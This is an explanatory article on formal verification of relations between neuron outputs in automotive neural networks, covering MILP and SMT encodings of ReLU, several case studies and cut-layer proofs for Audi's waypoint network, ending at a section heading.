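# Formal verification of relations between neuron outputs in neural networks used for automotive safety

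## Neuron outputs, relations between them, and what a formal proof covers

Formal verification of a neural network either proves mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set, or finds an input on which it does not. Most such proofs concern only the network's inputs and outputs. Some of the work on automated driving also states rules about the numbers the network computes in between, such as that two of them are never large at the same time, or that a certain pattern among them rules out a sharp left turn. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments on car networks between 2017 and 2022, with mathematical tools that are still used in 2026.

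*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) dates the first attempts to verify neural networks to the early 2000s, motivated mainly by avionics. It credits a 2010 paper with the first automatic verification of a network, using a method that could then handle some tens of neurons.

### Layers, neurons and ReLU

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. In a network that reads camera images, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel. The last might hold a steering angle, or the coordinates of the next point the car should drive towards. The layers in between are called inner or hidden layers. Each number a layer produces is the output, or activation, of one neuron.

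A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias to get a number z. An activation function then turns z into the output n. The activation function that matters most here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), n = max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns anything else into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. They don't change afterwards, so the trained network is a fixed mathematical function.

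Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, and proofs about it would be easy. ReLU adds a kink at z = 0, and a network with thousands of neurons has a great many kinks. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), uses a small example to show how little one can then tell from the weights. A network with two inputs, three inner ReLU neurons and weights of 1, −1 and 0 returns exactly the larger of its inputs. A second network has the same layout but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Anyone who tried only these three pairs would think it returns the larger input with small errors, but for 100 and 0 it returns 107.9.

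### Kinds of relation

A relation between neuron outputs is a condition on two or more of them. Usually it relates the network's inputs to its outputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) covers only properties of this kind and leaves the network's internals out of the specification. Each property has a precondition that describes the inputs and a postcondition that the outputs must meet. The properties that Leofante and colleagues found in the literature up to 2018 also concern only inputs and outputs. In a car, such a relation might link the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead to the manoeuvre that the network proposes.

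Other relations hold among neurons of one layer. For example, the outputs of two neurons may never add up to more than 1. Another example is a difference constraint, which gives a minimum and a maximum for the difference between two neuron outputs. Difference constraints were used in work on a network from Audi. Relations within a layer describe which combinations of neuron outputs the network can produce, and they seldom mean anything to a driver or a safety engineer.

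A relation can also link an inner layer to the output, so that whenever the inner neurons' outputs match a certain pattern, the network's output lies in a certain range. The proof is much smaller because it leaves out the earlier layers, but for the same reason it doesn't establish which images produce the pattern.

Finally, researchers have stated rules between concepts. They look for a concept embedding, a direction in a layer's output space that signals a human-understandable concept such as "arm", and then require, for example, that an arm never appears without a person. Such rules are easy to discuss with people who know nothing about neural networks. But a proof covers only the directions, so what it shows about safety on the road depends on how reliably they identify real arms and people.

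The same formula can be the goal of a proof or a step in one. If the goal is to prove that the network never steers left in a right bend, and this relation fails, the network has a fault. Verification tools also rely on intermediate statements, such as "the output of neuron 12 stays between 0 and 3.5", that matter only because they help prove the goal. A false intermediate statement makes the proof invalid, while one that is true but too weak leaves the proof incomplete, even though the network may be safe.

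The strength of the proof therefore depends on how the range of neuron 12 was obtained. If a tool derives the range from the weights and the input set, the range is as certain as the rest of the proof. An engineer can instead run the network on recorded drives and note the neuron's smallest and largest values. This gives an assume-guarantee proof, whose result is guaranteed only while neuron 12 stays inside the recorded range, so something else has to check the neuron's value during driving.

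### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network with its weights, a set of inputs, and a risk condition that describes the undesired outputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, define the risk condition as a conjunction of linear inequalities over the network's outputs. For example, if the output is a steering angle and negative numbers mean left, the condition could be "steering angle below −20 degrees". The verification tool searches the set for an input whose output meets the risk condition. Such an input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If the tool can show that no such input exists, it has proved that no input in the set leads to an undesired output.

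The best-known early case comes from aviation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks, with 300 ReLU neurons each, from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives distances, angles and speeds and scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. One property required that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Their tool proved this property for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

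The tool found a counterexample to a different property, which states that a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left" lead only to "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A third property required that "clear of conflict" never rank as the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues found this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so it was the property that needed correcting. This case supports the view, which Albarghouthi shares, that specifying a property is harder than verifying it.

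A time-out, as for the four networks above, leaves the question open. It suggests neither that the relation holds nor that a fault exists.

Earlier certification work tested the aircraft system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many untested encounters between any two tested ones. A proof covers every encounter in the stated input set, but none outside it. It also does not cover undesired outputs that the risk condition leaves out, and it does not carry over to a retrained network, because the weights have changed. Anyone who cites a proof in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, has to cite these limits with it.

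The value of a proof depends on the method being sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, calls a method sound if the property holds whenever the tool returns "holds". A complete method also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Many sound methods give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot. If no output in this set meets the risk condition, the network is safe. If some outputs do, the resulting alarm may be false.

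A verification method that is sound in theory can be unsound as implemented. Computers normally round numbers as they calculate, and Katz and colleagues allowed this for speed. They measured the accumulated rounding error at intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the complex solvers used in complete methods may contain heuristics that make them unsound. The paper concerns deployed networks, which present a further problem because the proof typically covers the network in exact arithmetic, while the processor in the car rounds at every step, and the order and precision of its calculations can differ from what the verifier assumed.

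### How solvers handle ReLU

Weighted sums are linear, and solvers have dealt efficiently with linear constraints for decades. ReLU is the obstacle. One established way around it is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), the solving of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose it is known that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The encoding introduces a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and replaces n = max(0, z) by four inequalities:

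- n ≥ 0
- n ≥ z
- n ≤ u·b
- n ≤ z − l(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last line becomes n ≤ z. Together with n ≥ z this gives n = z, and n ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the third line becomes n ≤ 0, so n = 0, and n ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last line becomes n ≤ z − l, which always holds in this case because z ≥ l. The two values of b therefore reproduce exactly the two branches of ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) proved this equivalence in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) extends it to the whole network, which is described exactly by the encodings of all its neurons together with the weighted sums, provided that all the bounds l and u are valid on the input set. *SART* (2026) still uses a slightly coarser form of the encoding, with one large constant in place of the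 separate l and u.

A neuron needs a variable b only if its z can be either positive or negative. If u is zero or less, the neuron's output is always zero, and if l is zero or more, the output always equals z. Tjeng and colleagues call the neurons that need b unstable. The number of unstable neurons largely determines how hard the problem is.

Tight bounds are therefore worth some effort. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. The tool uses the range of each input to work out the smallest and largest possible weighted sum, then repeats this layer by layer. Linear programming gives narrower bounds but takes longer. In a test on a network for handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues compared bounds computed for all possible images with bounds computed only for a small neighbourhood of the image being checked. The neighbourhood bounds reduced the mean solving time from 56 seconds to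 0.08 seconds.

A MILP solver first allows b to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the proof is complete. If the solution contains a fraction such as b = 0.5, the solver splits the problem into one with b = 0 and one with b = 1 and continues with each, as Leofante and colleagues describe. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls the MILP formulation the root of many verification algorithms, including those that solve only the relaxed problem because the exact one takes too long.

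SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution, split ReLU into two cases, either z ≤ 0 and n = 0, or z > 0 and n = z. One part of the solver picks a case for each neuron, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver goes back and tries a different case. For 300 neurons there are 2^300 combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex delays the choice of case. It keeps z and n as two variables that may temporarily violate n = max(0, z), and it repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into the two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the ranges of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every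 instance quickly. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adopts the procedure in a framework for convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

Neither approach is inherently faster. In a comparison by Katz and colleagues, a commercial MILP and linear programming solver solved three of eight test problems within four hours each, and Reluplex solved all eight. Later that year, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their MILP tool, with its tighter bounds, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters the network's classification.

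### Two neurons worked through

Suppose two neurons receive a single input x between −1 and 1 and compute n1 = max(0, x) and n2 = max(0, −x). The task is to find the largest possible value of n1 + n2.

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Together, the two ranges form a box, a set defined by a minimum and a maximum for each neuron. The box contains the point n1 = 1, n2 = 1, so a proof that uses only the box cannot rule out a sum of 2. But no x produces this point, because x would have to be both 1 and −1.

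For the exact encoding, both weighted sums have l = −1 and u = 1. The two variables, b1 and b2, have four combinations of values.

| b1 | b2 | What the inequalities force | n1 + n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | n1 = x, n2 = 0, x at least 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| 0 | 1 | n1 = 0, n2 = −x, x at most 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| 0 | 0 | n1 = n2 = 0, x = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | n1 = x, n2 = −x, x = 0 | 0 |

The sum n1 + n2 never exceeds 1, because n1 and n2 are never both positive. If the risk condition is "n1 + n2 is at least 1.5", all four cases contradict it and the network is safe. If the condition is "n1 + n2 is at least 0.8", the solver returns a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

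The relaxed problem, where b1 and b2 can take any value between 0 and 1, already gives the right limit for the sum. For a given x, n1 can be at most (1 + x)/2 and n2 at most (1 − x)/2, and these add up to 1. But the relaxed problem doesn't capture that the neurons exclude each other, since at x = 0 both can equal 0.5. Suppose the risk condition is "n1 and n2 are both at least 0.4". The relaxed problem has a solution, so the solver must split on b1, and one split completes the proof. With b1 = 0, n1 is zero and the condition fails. With b1 = 1, n1 equals x, so the condition requires x to be at least 0.4, but then n2 can be at most 0.3.

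Katz and colleagues use the same two neurons as their running example, with n1 + n2 as the network's output. By their equations, this output is the absolute value of x. They describe it as identical to the input, which is true only when x is 0 or more, the range their sample question covers. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) has a version with two inputs, in which the weighted sums are x1 + x2 and −(x1 + x2).

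In this small network the solver can start from x, so the engineer does not have to state the relation between n1 and n2. In a large network the proof may have to start at an inner layer, and the engineer must then describe which combinations of values can occur there. If the description is a box, which gives each neuron its own range, it includes n1 = n2 = 1. This combination never arises, but the proof has to cover it and may fail as a result. Adding the constraint n1 + n2 ≤ 1 excludes it. A constraint on n1 − n2 would not help with these two neurons, because the difference ranges from −1 to 1 both in the box and in the actual network. Difference constraints are useful where two neurons rise and fall together.

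### Why camera networks are hard to verify

For the aircraft system, the engineers could write down the input set. For example, "the other aircraft is far away" is an inequality on one input. Engineers can also write down the input set for car networks that receive a list of surrounding vehicles with positions and speeds.

When a network receives camera pixels, the first ingredient of the verification problem, a formal description of the input set, is missing. Cheng and colleagues give the example of requiring that the network never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The risk condition is simple, but the input set contains all images that show a strong right bend, in any weather and light and on any road surface, and nobody can state it as constraints on the brightness of individual pixels. Bollig makes the general point with an image classifier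 for animals, arguing that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise it.

Both obvious workarounds have drawbacks. The first is to drop the requirement that the image show a bend and allow every image, with any pixel values between 0 and 1. According to Cheng and colleagues, verification then always produces counterexamples that experts reject because they are too unlike anything a camera records on the road, such as images without any texture. These images lie outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving function is meant to work.

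Local robustness concerns one photograph and small changes to each of its pixels. It is easy to write down, which helps explain why so much research has dealt with it. In *Verification of the learned model*, their practical guidance on assurance, Grese and Pasareanu describe how SMT and MILP tools can prove that no change within a given limit alters the network's prediction. They also note that the guarantee covers only small regions around individual points. Even a thousand of these proofs, each for a different photograph of a right bend, would not prove that a property holds for right bends in general.

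Size is a separate difficulty. Cheng and colleagues describe images with millions of pixels and networks that can have millions of neurons. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons in 2017, but they allowed only slight changes to a given image, so a large fraction of the neurons never switched between zero and positive. Neurons that can switch are called unstable, and *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that exact MILP generally fails to give accurate bounds once a network has hundreds of them, even with powerful commercial solvers. A set as varied as "all right bends" would presumably make far more neurons unstable, so even an engineer who could define the set might not get an answer from the solver.

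Inner neurons are attractive for both reasons. Layers near the output are small compared with the image, so a proof that starts there involves few neurons. These layers may also encode the property that could not be expressed in pixels. A network trained to steer has to distinguish right bends from left ones somewhere, and a small additional classifier may be able to read the bend's direction from the neuron outputs. Whether it can must be tested by experiment. In the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues could not do this for vehicles in adjacent lanes, where the trained classifier performed hardly better than chance. They suspect that a network which condenses a large image into a few numbers discards the information it does not need for them, which may have included the traffic in the next lane.

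## Networks that read lists of vehicles: a lane-change predictor and a target-vehicle selector

Some networks in a car take a list of nearby vehicles as input, rather than an image. Other software builds this list from the sensor data, and the network uses it to propose a manoeuvre or select one vehicle. Because each input has a physical meaning, an engineer can write the input set as inequalities and verify the whole network.

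### A motion predictor for motorways

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria, did this for a network that suggests how a car should move when overtaking on a motorway. The network receives 84 numbers describing the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's possible actions, each of which combines a lateral velocity (how fast the car moves sideways) with a longitudinal acceleration.

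The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. With K curves, the probability density of an action a is

p(a) = w1·N(a; μ1, Σ1) + … + wK·N(a; μK, ΣK)

Here μk is the centre of curve k, Σk describes its spread, and the weights wk add up to 1. The mean of the whole distribution is w1·μ1 + … + wK·μK.

The safety rule is that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left while there is a vehicle to the left of the car. Cheng and colleagues made this precise by requiring the mean of the distribution to stay below a threshold, whose value they do not give. The abstract of the conference version, published at DATE 2018, states the mirror-image rule for the right lane, but the case study and its results concern the left.

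The researchers turned to proofs because the usual way of testing critical software does not work well for neural networks. Certification standards require tests to meet a coverage criterion such as MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which measures how thoroughly the tests exercise a program's branches. A network with a smooth arctangent activation function has no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion. With ReLU, every neuron is a branch, and the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

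Because the network reads a list of vehicles, both halves of the rule can be written directly as constraints, without defining what a vehicle looks like. The first half, "a vehicle on the left", restricts the inputs that describe the left neighbour, for example by requiring its position along the road to be within a few metres of the car's own. Every other input needs only a minimum and a maximum. The second half limits the network's outputs.

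The centres μk can be direct outputs of the network, so a limit on each of them is a linear constraint. A limit on the mean of the mixture is not linear, because the mean multiplies the centres by weights that the network also computes. An engineer can avoid this product by requiring every centre to stay below the threshold, which keeps the mean below it too because the weights add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues do not explain whether they encoded a limit on the mean or on each centre.

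For the proof, they used the MILP encoding from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by three of them (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), in which improvements to the encoding had made solving about a hundred times faster. They used the solver to find the largest lateral velocity that any permitted input can produce, rather than to get a yes-or-no answer. One can then compare this maximum with any threshold.

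### Results for six network sizes

Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and ran the solver on a virtual machine with 12 cores. They label the networks "I4×10" to "I4×60" without explaining the notation. It probably means four inner layers of 10 to 60 neurons each, for a total of 40 to 240 inner neurons.

| Network | Maximum lateral velocity with a vehicle on the left | Solving time |
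|---|---|---|
| I4×10 | 0.688497 | 5.4 s |
| I4×20 | 0.467385 | 549.1 s |
| I4×25 | 2.10916 | 28.2 s |
| I4×40 | 1.95859 | 645.9 s |
| I4×50 | 1.72781 | 13,351.2 s |
| I4×60 | not found | time-out |
| I4×60 | proved never larger than 3 m/s | 11,059.8 s |

Only the last row of the original table has a unit, but the other velocities are presumably also in metres per second. A car drifting left at 0.47 m/s takes about 7.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, compared with 1.7 seconds at 2.1 m/s. With a threshold of 1 m/s, the two smallest networks would satisfy the rule and the next three would violate it.

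Cheng and colleagues were surprised that networks trained on the same data differed in this way. Before the proofs, they had checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre, but this was evidently not enough. Training fits a network to its examples but doesn't determine its outputs for inputs between them. Size alone doesn't explain the differences either, since the maximum is lower for the network with 50 neurons per layer than for the one with 25. The table has only one network per size, so the random initial weights may matter as much. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future work build known safety rules into training.

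A high maximum is weaker evidence of a fault than a low maximum is of safety. The solver may combine the 84 inputs in any way the constraints allow, including ways that never occur in real traffic, such as neighbouring vehicles that overlap. The paper does not describe the scenes that produce the maxima, so the maximum of 2.1 m/s may come from an impossible scene, but the limit of 0.47 m/s holds for every scene in the input set.

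Solving time rose a hundredfold from 10 to 20 neurons per layer, dropped to a twentieth of that level at 25, and reached three hours and 42 minutes at 50. The number of neurons is a poor predictor of solving time because the weights determine how many neurons are unstable and how soon the solver can discard a subproblem.

This also helps explain how the solver could prove a limit of 3 m/s for the largest network even though it could not find the maximum. To find the maximum, the solver has to keep working on every subproblem whose relaxed version allows a higher value than the best found so far. To prove the limit, it can discard a subproblem as soon as its relaxed version allows no more than 3 m/s. If the true maximum is around 2 m/s, that removes many subproblems early. The proof still took more than three hours, and it rules out little, because a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a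 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds.

Even a low limit on the mean does not limit the tails of the distribution. A single bell curve with a mean of 0.47 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s has about 6% of its probability above 2 m/s. A mixture can have more. If one curve has weight 0.9 and is centred on 0, and another has weight 0.1 and is centred on 4 m/s, the mean is only 0.4 m/s, although one action in ten lies around 4 m/s. A limit on every centre would exclude this mixture, but the rule would also have to limit the spread to exclude the wide single curve.

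The tails of the distribution have no effect if the rest of the car uses only the mean. If the car instead draws an action at random or considers several likely ones, the proof does not cover the actions it may choose.

### A selector for adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind a slower vehicle, so it has to select which vehicle to follow. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes an open-source toolbox and uses a network that makes this selection as its verification example. The toolbox contains a verification engine, measures of how well test data cover the possible scenes, and a monitor for patterns of neuron outputs during driving. The paper appeared at a conference on computer-aided design in November 2019, according to fortiss.

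Two modules process the image from the front camera. One is YOLO, an object detector, which draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each vehicle. The other finds the boundaries of the car's own lane. The selector receives the boxes and the lane data and returns either the number of one box or "no target vehicle". It has ten slots for boxes. If the detector finds only eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the selector must not choose them.

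To write this as a verification problem, suppose that each slot holds four numbers, the position x and y of the box, its width w and its height h, and that an empty slot holds zeros. The paper does not specify the format, but any fixed code for "empty" works the same way. The input constraints for a scene with eight vehicles are then:

- every number in slots 1 to 8, and every number that describes the lane, lies between a stated minimum and maximum
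- x9 = y9 = w9 = h9 = 0
- x10 = y10 = w10 = h10 = 0

Let s1 to s10 be the network's scores for the ten slots and s0 its score for "no target vehicle". The risk condition for slot 9 is that s9 is at least as large as each of the other ten scores, which is a conjunction of ten linear inequalities. Slot 10 needs a second run with s10 in place of s9, because one run can check only a conjunction, not "9 or 10".

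These two runs do not cover the whole rule. In a scene with three vehicles, slot 4 is also empty, and the network might select it. Ten runs would cover every case. In each, one slot is empty, the others may hold anything, and the risk condition is that the empty slot gets the highest score.

Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Linear constraints cannot express softmax, but in *Maximum Resilience*, Cheng and colleagues prove that a rule that only compares probabilities can be rewritten as a linear constraint on the scores. For any positive number α, the probability of class i is at least α times that of class j exactly when the score of i is at least ln(α) plus the score of j. For example, the scores −1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of about 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721.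 The third probability is more than twice the second, and the third score is larger than 2 + ln(2), or about 2.69. For "which class ranks highest", α is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the tool can leave out softmax and compare the scores directly.

Whether one score is always higher than another is a relation between neuron outputs, and a separate range for each output may be too coarse to prove it. Suppose the tool finds that s9 lies between −2 and 1 and s0 between 0 and 3. The ranges overlap, so they do not rule out s9 = 1 with s0 = 0. If the tool can also prove that s9 − s0 is never more than −0.5, slot 9 can never have the highest score. The toolbox's engine can use separate ranges and also "octagons", which limit the sums and differences of pairs of neuron outputs.

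According to Cheng and colleagues, the engine can prove the rule for the selector in seconds. They print the command that starts the proof, but don't report a measured solving time, the network's size, how often the selector picks the right vehicle, or whether differently trained selectors would pass. The example shows how to state and check such a rule, but gives much less quantitative evidence than the table for the motion predictor.

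The *nn-dependability-kit* toolbox includes the selector example as an interactive notebook. Its developers warn on the project page that the free solver CBC may crash on some problems. The engine then calls GLPK, another free solver, which can also crash, so they strongly advise industrial users to choose the commercial solver CPLEX. For networks too large to verify as a whole, they recommend proving the property for the last few layers only and, if that fails, restricting the inputs of those layers to the ranges recorded on training data.

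The rule is modest because it only forbids the selector from choosing an empty slot, and still permits it to choose a vehicle in the wrong lane. A line of conventional code after the network could reject any answer that points to an empty slot, although the engineers would still have to decide what the car does next. "Choose the nearest vehicle in the car's own lane" would be a more useful requirement. One could try to express it through the positions of the boxes and the lane boundaries, but the paper does not attempt this.

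### Networks that control the distance

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues at the University of Genoa verified networks that perform the cruise control itself and output an acceleration. Each network receives the car's speed, the relative speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance to it. The researchers had no driving simulator, so they drew a million random inputs for each training set and labelled them with the accelerations computed by an existing production controller, which they treated as a black box. Speeds ranged from 0 to 50 m/s, relative speeds from −50 to 50 m/s and distances from 0 to 150 metres.

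They checked three properties. OutBounds requires the acceleration to stay between −3 and 1 m/s², the range of the original controller. Near0 forbids positive acceleration when the vehicle ahead is too close, and Far0 forbids braking when it is far away. The border between near and far is the distance TH·vr + D0, where TH is a minimum time gap, vr the relative speed and D0 a safety margin. In the published results TH is 1.5 seconds and D0 is 5 metres. A tolerance ε, set to 0 or 20 metres, exempts distances close to the border.

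Their tool, NeVer2, computes the set of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. In its fast settings this set may be too large, so "false" may be a false alarm. The complete setting computes the exact set. It gave these results:

| Network (inner neurons) | OutBounds | Near0, ε = 0 | Near0, ε = 20 | Far0, ε = 0 | Far0, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net0 (20, 10) | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds |
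| Net1 (50, 40) | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Net2 (20, 20, 20, 10) | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails |

Every run took less than a minute. For Near0 on Net2 with a tolerance of 20 metres, all the faster settings returned "false" and only the complete setting found that the property holds. No network satisfied both Near0 and Far0, even with the tolerance. As with the motion predictor, the outcome differed between networks trained on the same data.

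Some of the failures follow from the way the properties are written. With ε = 0, a distance exactly on the border counts as both near and far. Near0 requires an acceleration of at most zero and Far0 one of at least zero, so the network would have to output exactly zero along the entire border, which a trained approximation will hardly ever do. A tolerance of 20 metres removes the conflict by leaving a band 40 metres wide in which the network may brake or accelerate.

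The formula for the border raises a more serious doubt. Demarchi and colleagues first define the safety distance as the time gap multiplied by the car's own speed, but the properties use the relative speed instead. They define relative speed as that of the vehicle ahead relative to the car, which makes it negative when the vehicle ahead is slower. Read literally, Far0 then forbids braking 10 metres behind a vehicle that is 20 m/s slower, since 1.5·(−20) + 5 gives a border of −25 metres. This problem disappears if positive values mean that the gap is closing, but the paper leaves the sign convention unclear. A failed property may therefore reveal a fault in the formula rather than in the network.

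The input set also includes speed combinations that do not occur on a road. For example, a car at 50 m/s with a relative speed of 50 m/s would be following a vehicle at 100 m/s (360 km/h). As with the motion predictor, a property may fail only on such inputs. Demarchi and colleagues present the study mainly as evidence that their tool can check such networks quickly, and the results support that claim.

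Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, use a set of safe states to check that the car keeps its distance over the following seconds, which a limit on one acceleration does not show. Each state consists of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. From every state in the set, some permitted acceleration keeps the car in the set one time step later, whatever the vehicle ahead does within assumed limits. The controller is safe if it always chooses such an acceleration. A network verifier can check the whole condition because the car's motion over one step of 0.2 seconds is a linear function of the state and the acceleration, and linear inequalities describe the safe set.

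The study's neural cruise controller, which has one inner layer of 30 neurons, failed verification. Marabou, a network verifier, took one minute, and the complete procedure, which also checked the surrounding program code, took 21.4 minutes. In the counterexamples, the vehicle ahead brakes while the gap is too short, and the network brakes almost as hard as it can, but this is not enough. Only one of the study's four cruise controllers passed, a conventional controller that plans several steps ahead and also receives the acceleration of the vehicle in front. The network did not receive this acceleration, which may partly explain its failure.

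### Errors in the list of vehicles

All of these proofs assume that the list is correct. Nenchev and colleagues explicitly assume that their controllers have complete and accurate information about their surroundings at all times. On the road, the list comes from detectors that sometimes miss a vehicle, report one in the wrong place or report one that does not exist.

The rule for the motion predictor applies only when the list contains a vehicle on the left. If the detector misses that vehicle, the list describes a free left lane, and the network may suggest moving into it at any speed without violating what the solver proved. In the selector, a missed vehicle leaves a slot empty, and the proof guarantees that the network will not choose that slot. A false detection fills a slot, so the rule allows the car to follow a vehicle that isn't there.

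Proofs can allow for small measurement errors. If a sensor measures distance to within a metre, the engineer can widen the input ranges accordingly and prove the rule for the wider set. *Maximum Resilience* instead sets a limit on the total change across all of a classifier's inputs. As long as the change stays below this limit, any input that the network clearly assigned to a class keeps that class among its top-ranked answers. Cheng and colleagues propose the limit as an interface between the team that builds the sensors and the team that builds the network, so that the sensor team knows how much error the network can tolerate. They computed such limits for networks that recognise handwritten digits or choose a robot's manoeuvres, but not for the motion predictor or the selector.

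A missed vehicle replaces all the numbers in a slot at once, so it is not a small error in this sense. A limit large enough to allow for it would also allow one real traffic scene to turn into another. How often the detector misses vehicles, and in which conditions, must be measured on the road.

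## Audi's waypoint network: proofs that start at an inner layer

A network that computes its answer directly from the camera image doesn't need a list of vehicles, so a faulty detector can't affect it. But the engineer can no longer write the input set as inequalities. Cheng and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, released in 2019 and published at the DATE conference in 2020. They train a small classifier to recognise right bends from the network's inner neurons and start the proof at those neurons.

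Researchers tried the method on a network that Audi developed to compute a car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. This is called direct perception because the network goes from the image to numbers that a controller can use, without first detecting vehicles and lane markings. The network was a hot standby, a second system that runs alongside the main one and can take over from it.

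The goal was to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The network outputs a waypoint and an orientation, so "far to the left" has to be expressed as linear inequalities on those numbers, such as "the waypoint is more than 3 metres to the left of the car". Cheng and colleagues do not report the limits they used.

### The cut layer and the characterizer

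The engineer first chooses a cut layer near the output. For an image x, let c(x) be the list of neuron outputs at this layer, and let t be the calculation that the later layers perform. The network's output is then t(c(x)). In the illustration of the method, the cut layer is layer 17 and has five neurons. Cheng and colleagues give no sizes for the Audi network.

The engineer next trains the input property characterizer, h, a small classifier, without changing the Audi network. Someone labels each training image according to whether it shows a right bend. The engineer runs each image through the Audi network, records c(x), and trains h on these values to output 1 for right bends and 0 for everything else.

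The solver then checks whether there is a list of values v at the cut layer for which h(v) = 1 and t(v) meets the risk condition.

The characterizer and the remaining layers both take v as input, so the question does not involve pixels, and the solver can treat the two parts as one small network with two outputs. In the Audi network, the layers near the output consist of ReLU and batch normalisation, which in a trained network only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. The MILP encoding can therefore describe these layers exactly. If the characterizer is also built from ReLU neurons, "h(v) = 1" is another linear inequality, such as "the characterizer's score is above zero". Cheng and colleagues adapted their toolbox *nn-dependability-kit* to read the network and translate the question into MILP.

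The method assumes that h has perfect training and perfect generalisation. Perfect training means that h classifies every training image correctly, which is easy to check. Perfect generalisation means that h also classifies every other image correctly, so that h(c(x)) = 1 exactly when x shows a right bend. Nobody can check this, and perfect training is weak evidence for it, since a classifier with enough neurons can memorise its training images. Cheng and colleagues do not report their right-bend characterizer's error rate on images outside the training set.

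### The two lemmas

In the first lemma, the solver may pick any real numbers as cut-layer values.

*Lemma 1.* If no list of real numbers v satisfies both h(v) = 1 and the risk condition on t(v), then no image of a right bend leads to an undesired output.

Suppose the conclusion were false. Then some image x would show a right bend, and its output t(c(x)) would meet the risk condition. By perfect generalisation, h(c(x)) = 1, so c(x) would be a list of the kind the solver has ruled out. The proof does not depend on what the earlier layers compute, because their output is always a list of real numbers. The engineer can therefore leave out most of the network, including the millions of pixels, and still have a sound proof.

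If the solver finds a suitable v, the network may still be safe, since v may be a list that no image produces. Such a v is also less useful than an ordinary counterexample, because it comes without an image to run through the network, and finding an x with c(x) = v is itself a hard problem.

The second lemma narrows the solver's choice.

*Lemma 2.* Let S be a set that contains c(x) for every possible image x. If no v in S satisfies both h(v) = 1 and the risk condition on t(v), then no image of a right bend leads to an undesired output.

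The proof is the same, since c(x) always lies in S. Lemma 1 is the special case in which S contains every list of real numbers.

A tool can compute S from the weights and the range of each pixel, but the result is usually far too large for a proof. Even an exact S would include the cut-layer values of images that no road camera would record, and the network's outputs for those images can be arbitrary. The computed S is even larger because excess values accumulate over many layers.

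### A region built from recorded images

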